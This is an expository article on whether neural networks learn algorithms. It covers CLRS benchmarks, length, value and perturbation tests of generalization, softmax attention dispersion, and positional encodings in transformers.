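# Length, value and adversarial generalization as tests of whether a neural network has learned an algorithm

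## What does it mean for a neural network to learn an algorithm?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. Researchers have trained networks on tasks that computer science already solves with exact procedures, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a graph. A network that does well may have acquired something that works like the textbook procedure, or it may have acquired regularities that hold only for inputs like those it was trained on. Either could produce a high score on new inputs of the same kind, so researchers also test networks on different kinds of input. In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) proposed testing with longer inputs, numbers of unseen size and deliberately perturbed inputs, and wrote that a model which excels at all three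 "offers strong evidence of having internalized the underlying combinatorial procedure". How strong that evidence is depends on what "internalized" means and, before that, on what an algorithm is.

### Function, algorithm and lookup table

The second smallest number in the list 3, 7, 1, 9 is 3. The *function* for this task pairs every possible list with its second smallest number, without specifying how to find it. An *algorithm* is a procedure for finding it. One algorithm reads the list from left to right and keeps the smallest and second smallest numbers so far in memory. After 3 and 7, the memory holds (3, 7). The 1 is smaller than both, so the memory becomes (1, 3). The 9 changes nothing, and the algorithm returns 3. Another algorithm sorts the list into 1, 3, 7, 9 and returns the second entry. Both compute the same function, so they give the same answer for every list. *Reasoning Algorithmically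 in Graph Neural Networks* (Numeroso, 2024) makes the same distinction between a function, which relates inputs to outputs, and an algorithm, which specifies the exact procedure for converting one into the other.

A *lookup table* stores inputs with their answers. It needs 10,000 rows to cover every list of four digits and 100,000 to cover every list of five. The table is as accurate as any algorithm on the lists it contains, but it has no answer for a missing list. A trained network is rarely a literal table, since it returns some output for every input. It can still resemble one if its outputs are correct on and near its training examples and arbitrary elsewhere.

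The scanning algorithm can be proved correct even on lists that nobody has tried. Its precondition is that the list has at least two numbers, and its postcondition is that the returned number is second when the list is sorted. After the first two numbers, the memory holds the two smallest seen so far. Each further step preserves that property, so it still holds at the end of a list of any length. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) uses sorting to contrast algorithms with neural networks. A good sorting algorithm is guaranteed to work on every input that meets its precondition. Researchers can show that a network sorts certain lists, including some longer than those in training, but they have no guarantee that it works for all lengths, or even for all lists of one length.

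### What examples can and cannot fix

In training by examples, someone draws inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$ from a distribution $D$, measures the network's error on them with a loss function $\ell$, and adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the average loss. For a network $h$, the quantity of interest is the expected loss over the whole distribution, and the available one is the average over a finite sample of $m$ examples:

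$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad \hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

A low average error on fresh examples from $D$ is good statistical evidence about *in-distribution* inputs, which are drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, but it provides no evidence about inputs that $D$ never produces. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test draws its inputs from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in some stated way.

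More data of the same kind does not always help, because the examples may fit several functions equally well. Suppose no training list contains a repeated number. Then "the second entry of the sorted list" and "the smallest number above the minimum" agree on every example, however many there are. On the list 1, 1, 5, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 5. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two standard graph searches. Breadth-first search visits nodes in order of their distance from a starting node, and depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes. Each records, for every node, the node from which the search reached it. A tree has only one path from the starting node to each other node, so the two records are identical, and training on trees can't teach a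 network one search rather than the other.

The same study shows that an in-distribution score can reveal little about out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. One task was to find a graph's bridges, the edges whose removal splits off part of the graph. During training, the network's in-distribution accuracy became almost perfect while its OOD accuracy was about 30%. With further training, OOD accuracy rose above 90%, but in-distribution accuracy could barely rise because it was already near its maximum.

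### Attention and message passing

Most of the networks in this field combine information from many items in one of two ways. The first is *softmax attention*, the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set it out as follows. The network computes a query vector $q$ and, for each of $n$ items, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The dot product of query and key gives each item a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

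$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\theta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\theta)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i v_i.$$

The temperature $\theta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. Suppose an attention head (one such unit) has to pick out the smallest number in 3, 7, 1, 9, and scores each number by its negative: −3, −7, −1, −9. At temperature 1, the number 1 gets a weight of 0.88, 3 gets 0.12, and the others get almost none, so the weighted average is 1.25. At temperature 0.5, the average is 1.04. The output comes close to the minimum but doesn't reach it, because every number keeps some weight.

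Finding the second smallest number is harder. The 3 would have to score higher than the 1 in the list 1, 3, 7 but lower in the list 0, 1, 3, so scoring each number on its own cannot work. The network needs a further stage that compares the numbers with one another. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues remark that this task may be hard to learn even in-distribution.

The second way is the message passing of a *graph neural network*. Every node $v$ of a graph has a state $h_v$, a vector of numbers, and repeatedly updates it from the states of its neighbours $N(v)$:

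$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \bigoplus_{u\in N(v)}\psi\big(h_v^{(t)},h_u^{(t)},e_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

Here $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $\psi$ computes a message from each neighbour. The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for an operation that ignores the order of the messages, such as their sum, mean or maximum, and $\phi$ produces the new state. Training shapes $\psi$ and $\phi$, and because all nodes share them, the same network can run on a graph with three nodes or three thousand.

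### Bellman-Ford and algorithmic alignment

This update closely resembles a classical method for shortest paths, the Bellman-Ford algorithm. The algorithm keeps an estimate $d_v$ of the distance from a source to each node. At the start the source has 0 and every other node has infinity. In each round every node checks whether a route through a neighbour is shorter than its current estimate, where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$:

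$$d_v \leftarrow \min\Big(d_v,\ \min_{u\in N(v)}\,(d_u + w_{uv})\Big).$$

Take three nodes A, B and C, with A as the source, and edges of length 2 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 7 between A and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| After round 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In round 1, node C can use only its direct edge, of length 7, because B's estimate is still infinite. In round 2, C's estimate drops to 2 + 3 = 5, the length of the route through B. Further rounds change nothing. With positive edge lengths like these, a graph of $n$ nodes never needs more than $n-1$ rounds.

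Numeroso sets the two updates side by side. If $\bigoplus$ and $\phi$ both take a minimum, all that remains for training to find is the message $d_u + w_{uv}$, a sum of two numbers. A plain feed-forward network that receives the whole graph at once would have to find the entire loop. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, named this kind of fit *algorithmic alignment* and gave it a measure. Split the network into $n$ modules, and suppose that replacing each module with a function $f_i$ makes the network simulate the algorithm. Let $C(f_i)$ be the number of examples a module needs in order to learn $f_i$ to a set accuracy with a set probability. The network aligns with the algorithm at level $M$ if

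$$n\cdot\max_i C(f_i) \le M,$$

and a small $M$ means good alignment. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) recasts the idea as a match between two diagrams, one of the network's computation and one of the algorithm's. It does so for dynamic programming, the large family of methods, Bellman-Ford among them, that build a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems.

Both kinds of network can represent the shortest-path function on graphs of bounded size, and alignment concerns how easily they learn it. Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment reduces the number of examples needed, under simplifying assumptions that include training the modules one after another on correct intermediate values. Their theorem covers only test inputs from the training distribution, so it does not apply to graphs larger than those in training.

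Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained graph neural networks on 20-node graphs to carry out Bellman-Ford together with breadth-first search. They measured how often a network predicted the correct predecessor, the node just before a given one on its shortest path. A network that combined messages by taking the maximum, which is equivalent to taking the minimum once the signs are flipped, scored 96.8% on new 20-node graphs and 88.8% on 100-node graphs. A version that took the mean fell from 93.2% to 43.9%. There were only 35 test graphs of each size, but the 45-point gap on 100-node graphs is unlikely to be due to chance.

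### Neural algorithmic reasoning, CLRS and hints

Veličković and Blundell named this line of work *neural algorithmic reasoning* and described it as building networks that can execute algorithmic computation. Part of the motive is practical. A route planner has to reduce traffic and weather to one number per road before a classical algorithm can start, which loses information. A network that carries out the same steps on richer internal states might avoid that loss.

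Training on small inputs and testing on larger ones became the field's usual check. Veličković, Ying and colleagues justified it by analogy with programmers, who inspect small cases by hand and expect the algorithm they derive to work on graphs of any size. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) made the check standard. The benchmark covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* (CLRS), including algorithms for sorting, searching, graphs, strings and geometry. It represents every problem as a graph, so in a sorting task each list element is a node. Training inputs have 16 nodes and test inputs have 64. The numbers in both come from the range 0 to 1, so the standard test changes the size of the problem but not the range of the numbers. In the first experiments, a message-passing network scored over 90% in-distribution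 on nearly all tasks but averaged 45% on the larger inputs.

CLRS also supplies *hints*, the intermediate states of the reference algorithm, which can serve as additional training targets. For Bellman-Ford, they include the successive rows of distances in the table above. For the scanning algorithm, they would be the memory contents (3, 7), (1, 3), (1, 3). All sorting algorithms give the same output for the same input, so within the benchmark only the hints distinguish insertion sort from quicksort.

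It is less clear whether hints improve the final answers on larger inputs. They seemed to in the 2019 shortest-path experiments, where a network trained without intermediate targets scored 78.8% on 100-node graphs, ten points below the same network trained with them. Mahdavi and colleagues then compared training with and without hints on all 30 CLRS algorithms. The fully connected message-passing network averaged 51% on out-of-distribution inputs with hints and 60% without, and it did better without them on 22 of the 30 algorithms.

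### Right answers and intended steps

The claim that a network has learned an algorithm can mean that it gives the right answer on every valid input, or that it reaches its answers by the algorithm's steps. Veličković and Blundell describe networks that imitate an algorithm by matching its output and, "in the strongest case", its intermediate steps.

The second claim is stronger. If a network carries out every step of a correct algorithm exactly, on every input, the algorithm's proof of correctness applies to the network too. But correct answers on every input don't imply that the network follows the algorithm's steps. As the scanning and sorting methods show, a network could return the second smallest number of every list without ever storing a "smallest so far". Veličković, Ying and colleagues scored the steps and the final answers separately. On 20-node graphs, the network trained without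 targets for the intermediate steps named 95.6% of the final predecessors correctly, but matched Bellman-Ford on only 79% of predecessors when averaged over all the steps.

What counts as a step also depends on the level of description. The textbook's insertion sort moves an element backwards one place at a time until it fits. The CLRS hints record the whole movement as one step, because a graph neural network can examine all positions at once, so a network could match every hint without following the textbook line by line.

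Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a precise account of what following the steps would involve. Early philosophical accounts asked only for some mapping from a system's states to the algorithm's states, and critics objected that such mappings come too cheaply. Geiger and colleagues require the causal structure to match as well. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm, let $\tau$ translate network states into algorithm states, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Then, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

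$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Changing the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Suppose a network reads 3, 7, 1, and a researcher thinks part of its internal state stores the pair (1, 3). The researcher overwrites that part with its contents from a run on 5, 8, 1, where the pair would be (1, 5), and lets the network read the final 9. If the network implements the scan and the researcher has found the right part, the network should return 5, even though 5 is not in its input.

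An experiment of this kind requires access to the network's internals. Tests that only change the inputs test the first claim directly, but support the second only to the extent that no other mechanism would give the same answers. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) found such a mechanism in a network whose answers about which nodes a source can reach were all correct on a large out-of-distribution test set.

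## How are the three tests defined?

Each of the three tests keeps the task the same and changes the input distribution. Hashemi and colleagues write $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the training distribution and $D_{\mathrm{te}}$ for the test distribution. The *OOD risk* of a network $h$, written $R_{D_{\mathrm{te}}}(h)$, is its expected loss on the test distribution. By their definition, the network generalizes from $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ to $D_{\mathrm{te}}$ if this risk "remains comparable" to $R_{D_{\mathrm{tr}}}(h)$, its risk on the training distribution. Researchers estimate both risks by the average loss on a finite sample.

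### Longer, larger and perturbed inputs

In a test of *length generalization*, the lists are longer than in training but their numbers come from the same range. If training lists have $n_{\mathrm{tr}}$ items and test lists have $n_{\max}$, the condition is

$$D_{\mathrm{te}}(\mathcal{X}) \subsetneq (\mathbb{R}^{>0})^{n_{\max}}, \qquad n_{\max} > n_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

The left-hand part restricts the inputs to lists of positive numbers, although two of the eleven tasks also include negative ones. Hashemi and colleagues take a good result as a sign that the network's method, whether parallel or recursive, can grow with the input, and that the network has not memorised "a fixed shallow circuit". They trained single-layer networks on eight items and tested them on 64, or on 16 for the two graph tasks. A single layer carries out the same number of successive steps however long the list is, so these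 networks could only have learned a parallel method.

In a test of *value generalization*, the length stays the same and some of the numbers are new. Writing $\mathrm{supp}$ for the set of inputs that a distribution can produce, the condition is

$$\mathrm{supp}(D_{\mathrm{te}}(\mathcal{X})) \setminus \mathrm{supp}(D_{\mathrm{tr}}(\mathcal{X})) \neq \varnothing,$$

with the further requirement that the new inputs contain magnitudes that never occurred in training. For arithmetic and dynamic programming, Hashemi and colleagues call success here "the clearest evidence that the model has learned the *rule*" and not a lookup table of seen inputs. One of their tasks shows why an in-distribution test might not be enough. The network has to find the $k$-th smallest of eight integers between 1 and 10. If order is ignored, only 24,310 such collections exist, and training used 100,000 examples. A fresh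 test list will therefore usually repeat a training list in a different order, and a table that ignores order could score well. The same table would have no entry for the integers from 11 to 21 in the value test.

In a test of *adversarial generalization*, a map $\mathcal{A}$ changes each input within a set limit $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathcal{A}(x), \qquad \|x_{\mathrm{adv}} - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

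The value of $p$ determines how to measure the change. With $p=\infty$, the limit applies to the largest change in any one number, and with $p=1$, it applies to the sum of all the changes. If $p=\infty$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the list 3, 7, 1, 9 may become 4, 6, 2, 9 but not 3, 7, 1, 11. The risk must stay low under the worst change the limit allows. Hashemi and colleagues say this test probes the stability and smoothness of the function the network has learned. The test also raises the problem of which answer counts as correct after the change.

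Mahdavi and colleagues tested networks on larger inputs (the length test), and Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, tested them on larger numbers (the value test). Hashemi and colleagues then proposed the adversarial test as a third axis. The test they ran was milder than the one they defined, because they changed each number with probability one half by a random integer and did not search for the worst change. In the abstract of the published version, they wrote of "perturbative noise" instead of adversarial attacks.

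A pass on one test does not imply a pass on another. A procedure with ten counters, one for each integer from 1 to 10, can find the $k$-th smallest number in a list of any length by counting how often each integer occurs, but it can't handle the number 11. A fixed sequence of comparisons that swaps pairs in set positions can sort numbers of any size, but only a fixed count of them, such as eight. The transformer variant that Back de Luca and colleagues introduced has a similar restriction. Its attention weights depend only on the items' positions, not their values, and because the position codes were fixed, the design did not extend to longer lists.

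### How close is "comparable"?

A correct algorithm has zero risk on both distributions. The definition requires only that the two risks be "comparable", and it gives no threshold. A network that answers 60% of in-distribution inputs and 60% of longer ones correctly would meet it without having learned a correct procedure. Requiring both risks to be near zero would be closer to the idea of an algorithm.

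Even then, a finite sample can miss errors. The standard CLRS test set has 32 inputs per task. If a network solves all 32, its true error rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 inputs and no errors, that upper limit falls to 0.3%.

The score also depends on what counts as one answer. A shortest-path network predicts a predecessor for every node, and CLRS reports the share of nodes that it gets right. Mahdavi and colleagues also counted the graphs on which every node was right. They trained on 16-node graphs and tested on 32-node graphs in which each node again had four neighbours. For Bellman-Ford, the network got 99.57% of nodes right but only 87.5% of graphs. Independent errors would give about the same share of correct graphs, since $0.9957^{32} \approx 0.87$. For Floyd-Warshall, which finds shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, the network got 64.5% of individual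 predictions right but no graph entirely right.

Yes-or-no tasks have a different weakness, because one answer can be much more common than the other. In the subset-sum problem, a network must decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. A random list of 64 integers between −5 and 5 almost always contains a subset with any given sum from 1 to 10. Unless researchers balance the yes and no answers in the test set, a network that always answered yes would score close to 100% on long lists.

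When the answer is a number, the usual loss is the squared error, and this can't be compared across ranges if the answers themselves grow. Suppose a network's prediction $\hat{y}$ is always too high by the same fraction $r$ of the correct answer $y$. Then

$$(\hat{y}-y)^2 = r^2y^2,$$

so answers twice as large give a squared error four times as large, although the network has become no worse in relative terms. In the fractional knapsack problem, the task is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable selection of items, or parts of items. Hashemi and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 125 for a standard transformer on longer lists and 394 on larger numbers. Items in the value test were worth 16 on average, compared with 5.5 in training. If nothing else changed, the best totals would be about three times as large, and an unchanged relative error would raise the squared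 error more than eightfold. The two figures therefore do not show which change did more harm.

Squared error also doesn't show how many answers are exactly right. If the answers are whole numbers, a mean squared error of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of predictions are off by one and the rest are exact, or that every prediction is off by a half. Researchers can divide the error by the typical squared size of the answers, or they can count exact answers. Hashemi and colleagues later moved towards counting. Their first version scored knapsack with indivisible items, bin packing, balanced partition and coin change by squared error, but their conference slides list these as classification tasks.

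### New numbers among old ones

The value condition is also loose, because it requires only that some test magnitudes be new. Hashemi and colleagues used test ranges that are either *nested*, containing the whole training range, or *disjoint*, containing none of it.

| Task | Training range | Test range | Test values also in training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset sum | −5 to 5 | −20 to 20 | 11 of 41 (27%) |
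| 3SUM (do three numbers add up to a target?) | −20 to 20 | −375 to 375 | 41 of 751 (5%) |
| $k$-th smallest | 1 to 10 | 11 to 21 | none |
| Floyd-Warshall | 1 to 15 | 16 to 30 | none |

Six other tasks also had disjoint ranges. In the remaining task, on whether nodes are connected, the "value" was the probability of an edge, so the test changed the density of the graph rather than the size of any number.

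The overlap in subset sum is less serious for whole lists than for single numbers. If all 41 integers are equally likely, a list of eight consists entirely of old values about once in 37,000 draws. But a list contains about two old values on average, and these are sometimes enough to reach the target. For the target 5 and the list −17, −12, 2, 3, 8, 11, 14, 19, a network could ignore every new number and still find 2 + 3.

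Back de Luca and colleagues trained on numbers between −2 and 2 and tested on numbers between $-2c$ and $2c$, for increasing values of $c$. For each list, they first drew a lower and an upper bound and then drew the numbers between the two. In the tests, they rejected any pair of bounds that lay entirely inside the training range. A test list could still contain only numbers from that range. With bounds of −1 and 2.2, for example, a list of eight numbers would fall entirely below 2 about 60% of the time. Lists with no new numbers are rare overall, and the researchers showed that their probability shrinks at least as fast as $1/(nc^2)$, where $n$ is the length of the list.

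Disjoint ranges remove the overlap but can make the task easier. In the Floyd-Warshall test, edges have lengths from 16 to 30. Any route with two edges is at least 32 long, so a detour is never shorter than a direct edge. A network could be right about every pair of nodes joined by an edge just by copying that edge's length from the input. In training, where lengths run from 1 to 15, detours are often shorter, as the route through B was in the three-node example. Multiplying every length by 16 would avoid the problem. The example's edges would become 32, 48 and 112, all outside the training range, and the route through B would still be the shortest, at 80.

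### Why experience with images is a poor guide

Much of the research on OOD performance concerns image classifiers. Mahdavi and colleagues argued in 2022 that its findings do not carry over to algorithmic tasks. On some image benchmarks, accuracy on the shifted images rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy and is often close to it, so the classifier that is more accurate in-distribution is usually more accurate OOD too. On algorithmic tasks, all the networks often score near the maximum in-distribution, as on the bridges task, so those scores can't be used to predict which network will do better OOD. One CLRS task is to find a graph's articulation points, the nodes whose removal splits it. All the architectures reached 100% in-distribution, but their OOD accuracies ranged from 69% to 88%.

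The differences appear even between networks with the same architecture. On a task about finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations, several networks reached 99.5% accuracy in-distribution, but on larger inputs some scored about 60% and others about 80%. Mahdavi and colleagues then blended the weights of two such networks in varying proportions. Along half of one path between them, in-distribution and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions. In-distribution scores are therefore little help in choosing among trained networks. OOD scores would help, but the inputs used to choose a network could no longer serve as an independent test of it.

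Data augmentation, a common remedy for images, often produces training examples with wrong answers when the task is algorithmic. It creates extra examples by altering existing ones and assumes that the correct answer stays the same or changes in a simple way. Mixup, for example, averages two inputs and uses the average of their answers. In sorting, the lists (1, 9) and (8, 2) average to (4.5, 5.5), which is already sorted. Their sorted versions, (1, 9) and (2, 8), average to (1.5, 8.5), so Mixup would train the network on a wrong answer. DropEdge removes random edges from a graph and keeps the old answer, but in a depth-first search around a ring of nodes, removing one edge can reverse every predecessor pointer. Researchers can still alter an input, but they must run the reference algorithm again to get the new answer.

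Mahdavi and colleagues raised the average out-of-distribution (OOD) score from 61% to 74% by using 100 times more training data, a different way of numbering nodes and a hybrid of two networks. Later work extended the comparison from larger inputs to larger numbers. In 2024, Back de Luca and colleagues found that a standard transformer and their position-based variant both improved in-distribution with more training examples. On five numerical tasks, including sorting and running totals, the standard transformer was much less stable as the test range widened.

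A near-perfect OOD score can also mislead, because it applies only to the distribution tested. On bridge finding, the hybrid network reached 98.7% on the larger CLRS graphs, where most bridges belong to simple chains that branch off the main part. Mahdavi and colleagues built 1,000 harder pairs of graphs. One graph in each pair had two dense clusters joined by a single edge, which is a bridge. The other had a second edge between the clusters, so the original edge was not a bridge. The network classified the original edge correctly in both graphs in only seven pairs (0.7%). Random guessing would succeed in 25% of pairs, and always giving the same answer for both graphs would succeed in none.

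### What counts as longer or larger?

CLRS usually joins each pair of nodes with probability one half, so larger graphs also have more neighbours per node: 7.5 on average in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph. A low score on the standard length test could therefore come from either change. Mahdavi and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of neighbours at every node, and found that the more harmful change depended on the algorithm. For depth-first search, node accuracy was 82% when the number of nodes doubled and 99% when the number of neighbours doubled. For Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, it was 95% with twice as many nodes and 86% with twice as many neighbours.

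A longer input can also change the numbers a network receives. CLRS labels node $i$ of an $n$-node graph with the number $(i-1)/n$, so neighbouring labels differ by 1/16 in training and 1/64 in the test. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs and gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. The graph had a familiar size and structure, but its labels ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1, and the network failed. When they used random increasing labels for some of the training graphs, the average score on seven tasks that depend on node order rose from 60% to 66%. Intermediate results can also grow with length. A running total of eight numbers no larger than 2 cannot exceed 16, but with 64 numbers it can reach 128.

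In these experiments, each number in a list enters the network as one real-valued input. Eight numbers take up eight positions whether they are below 10 or in the thousands, so researchers can change the length of the list and the size of its numbers separately. They can't do this if they write the numbers in digits, because larger numbers then make the input longer. With one position for each digit or comma, the list 3, 7, 1, 9 takes up seven positions, and 3000, 7000, 1000, 9000 takes up 19. Writing numbers in digits also changes what is new to the network, because 4718 may never have occurred in training although all its digits have.

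A third encoding gives every whole number its own symbol and learned vector. The vector for a number that never occurred in training would still have its random starting value, so the network would have no information about the number's size. Some experiments combine encodings. Back de Luca and colleagues gave transformers lists of named categories with values, such as "Cat5" followed by 1.23, and asked for the minimum or sum over certain categories. The transformers received the names as text and the values as real numbers. Training used category numbers from 1 to 20 and values up to 5, while the tests used category numbers from 21 to 40 and values up to 50. The network had to calculate with the new values but only match the new category numbers.

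The encoding also affects what counts as a small perturbation. Going from 999 to 1000 changes a single real-valued input by 1, but if the number is encoded as digits, it replaces all three and adds a fourth. Conversely, replacing one digit can turn 1000 into 9000, which changes the value by 8,000.

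## Why do longer inputs cause failures?

When an input gets longer, softmax attention has to divide its weight among more items, some items are at positions that never occurred in training, and a network that repeats one learned step must repeat it many more times. A network can handle one of these changes and fail under another.

### Attention weights flatten as the list grows

When softmax attention had to pick out the smallest of the four numbers 3, 7, 1 and 9, it gave the right one 88% of the weight. Veličković and colleagues proved that such a share must shrink towards zero as a list grows, and they call this flattening *dispersion*. Suppose every score $s_k$ lies between a lowest value $m$ and a highest value $M$, however many items there are, and let $\delta = M - m$ be the spread. The numerator of an item's weight is at most $\exp(M/\theta)$. The denominator is a sum of $n$ terms,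 each at least $\exp(m/\theta)$. Therefore

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\theta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_j/\theta)} \le \frac{\exp(M/\theta)}{n\exp(m/\theta)} = \frac{\exp(\delta/\theta)}{n}.$$

If $\delta$ and $\theta$ stay fixed, doubling the number of items halves this limit.

The spread determines when the limit starts to matter. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, while the model read a code file of about 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The average over its attention heads was 5.69. In the most favourable case, one item has the top score and all the others have the bottom score. At temperature 1, the top item's weight is then

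$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+n-1}, \qquad e^{5.69}\approx 296.$$

A list with a single 9 among 3s could produce this case. If the head returns the weighted average of the numbers, the results are:

| Items in the list | Weight on the 9 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 8.7 |
| 1,024 | 22% | 4.3 |
| 16,384 | 2% | 3.1 |

Training on 16-item lists can teach later layers to turn 8.7 into 9, but not what to do with the 4.3 that a longer list produces. With enough items, the average becomes indistinguishable from that of a list containing only 3s. The network then gives both lists the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. Veličković and colleagues proved that this happens once the weight on the 9 falls below the computer's rounding precision. In 32-bit arithmetic with a spread of 5.69, their proof guarantees an error only beyond about 2.5 billion items.

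Errors appear much sooner in practice. The same researchers trained a network with one attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the highest-priority item. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing would give 10%.

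Dispersion may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The priorities always come from the same range, so the top two are closer together in larger sets. On average they differ by about 0.06 among 16 items and by about 0.001 among 1,024. A small scoring error can then rank the wrong item first, in which case even taking the exact maximum of the scores would give the wrong answer.

The proof only works if the scores stay within fixed bounds. Veličković and colleagues derived those bounds for transformers with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, which can produce only a bounded range of queries and keys, however long the input. The same reasoning covers real numbers from a fixed range, as in the length test. The temperature must also be above zero, because at zero softmax puts all its weight on the highest score.

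The theorem leaves open the possibility that some heads work at practical lengths. The largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and in the most favourable case a head with that spread would still put 99.4% of its weight on the right item among 16,384. But training on short lists does little to produce such a wide spread, because once the right item has 95% of the weight, widening the spread further barely reduces the loss.

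### Adaptive temperature

Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the spread, so at temperature 0.5 the best-case weight among 1,024 items would rise from 22% to 99%. This helps only when the right item has the highest score, because the 99% goes to the highest-scoring item even if it is wrong.

Veličković and colleagues therefore adjusted the temperature separately for each input, a method they call *adaptive temperature*. The network first computes its weights as usual and measures their entropy, which is zero if one item has all the weight and greatest if all items have equal weight. A formula then converts the entropy into a temperature no higher than 1. To fit the formula, they collected inputs on which the right item did not have the highest score, and found the temperature that maximized that item's weight on each input.

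They applied this to the trained maximum-finding networks without retraining them. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The gains were consistent across the ten runs, but they recovered little of the lost accuracy.

The formula did not transfer directly to Gemma 2B on a text version of the CLRS tasks. In text, a number often takes up several tokens, so a head that puts all its weight on one token can miss part of the number. When the researchers also used adaptive temperature while fine-tuning the model, it did better on nearly all 30 algorithms, but the exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort. They call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it. Hashemi and colleagues made a larger change, replacing softmax with max-plus attention, which uses maxima instead of weighted averages.

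### Positions that never occurred in training

Copying a list depends on the order of its items, unlike finding the maximum. Transformers usually receive the order through a *positional encoding*, which adds information about position to the items or to the attention scores. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) analysed a single head whose attention depends only on position.

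Suppose an attention head must attend to the item just before the current one, and training lists have at most 20 items. One common encoding learns a separate vector for each position. Training shapes the first 20 vectors, but the rest keep their random starting values. At position 30, the head should attend to position 29. Nothing distinguishes the vector for 29 from those for 21 to 28, so the head has at most a one-in-nine chance of being right. In simulations it was right only 3.4% of the time, because the highest score usually went to the current position or to one of the first 20.

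A *relative* encoding solves this case because it bases the score on the distance between two positions, and one step back is the same distance at position 30 as at position 10. Copying is harder because the distance grows with the sequence. If the original fills the first half of a sequence and the copy fills the second, each item is 10 positions before its copy in a sequence of 20, but 20 positions before it in a sequence of 40. A head whose score peaks at one fixed distance can't copy correctly at both lengths.

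Han and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on seven such tasks with five kinds of encoding. Only six of the 35 combinations reached 50% accuracy at new positions, and a score calculated from the encoding and the task alone separated those six from the rest. The analysis leaves out tasks such as sorting, where the position to attend to depends on the items' values.

A network can sometimes use the content of an input to make up for missing information about position. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) cites an earlier finding that transformers can copy strings longer than those they were trained on if no symbol repeats, but fail if symbols do repeat. When every symbol is unique, a network can look up the one it has just copied and take the one after it. Repeats can make this lookup ambiguous, because the same symbol may be followed by different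 symbols in different places.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, offered a more general rule. They conjectured that transformers tend to handle new lengths when a short program in RASP, a language modelled on the operations of a transformer, solves the task for every length. The encoding still has to suit the task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256, using nine encodings and three model sizes. No encoding worked for every task:

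- Sinusoidal encodings, which represent a position by waves of different frequencies, worked for retrieving the item at a stated index.
- Relative encodings worked for finding the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.
- For brackets nested to any depth, only transformers without a positional encoding succeeded, and only in one of five runs with one of the 27 designs.

A pass at new lengths may therefore depend on researchers having tried many encodings and kept the one that suited the task.

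One current remedy is to train the network on such varied position values that longer inputs no longer bring new ones. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) did this in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* by using randomly sampled real numbers as positions during training, instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their network did better on length tests. Mahdavi and colleagues had used the same idea when they gave graph nodes random increasing labels. The network in *Position as Probability* (2025) instead keeps a probability distribution over possible positions and updates it as it processes the sequence.

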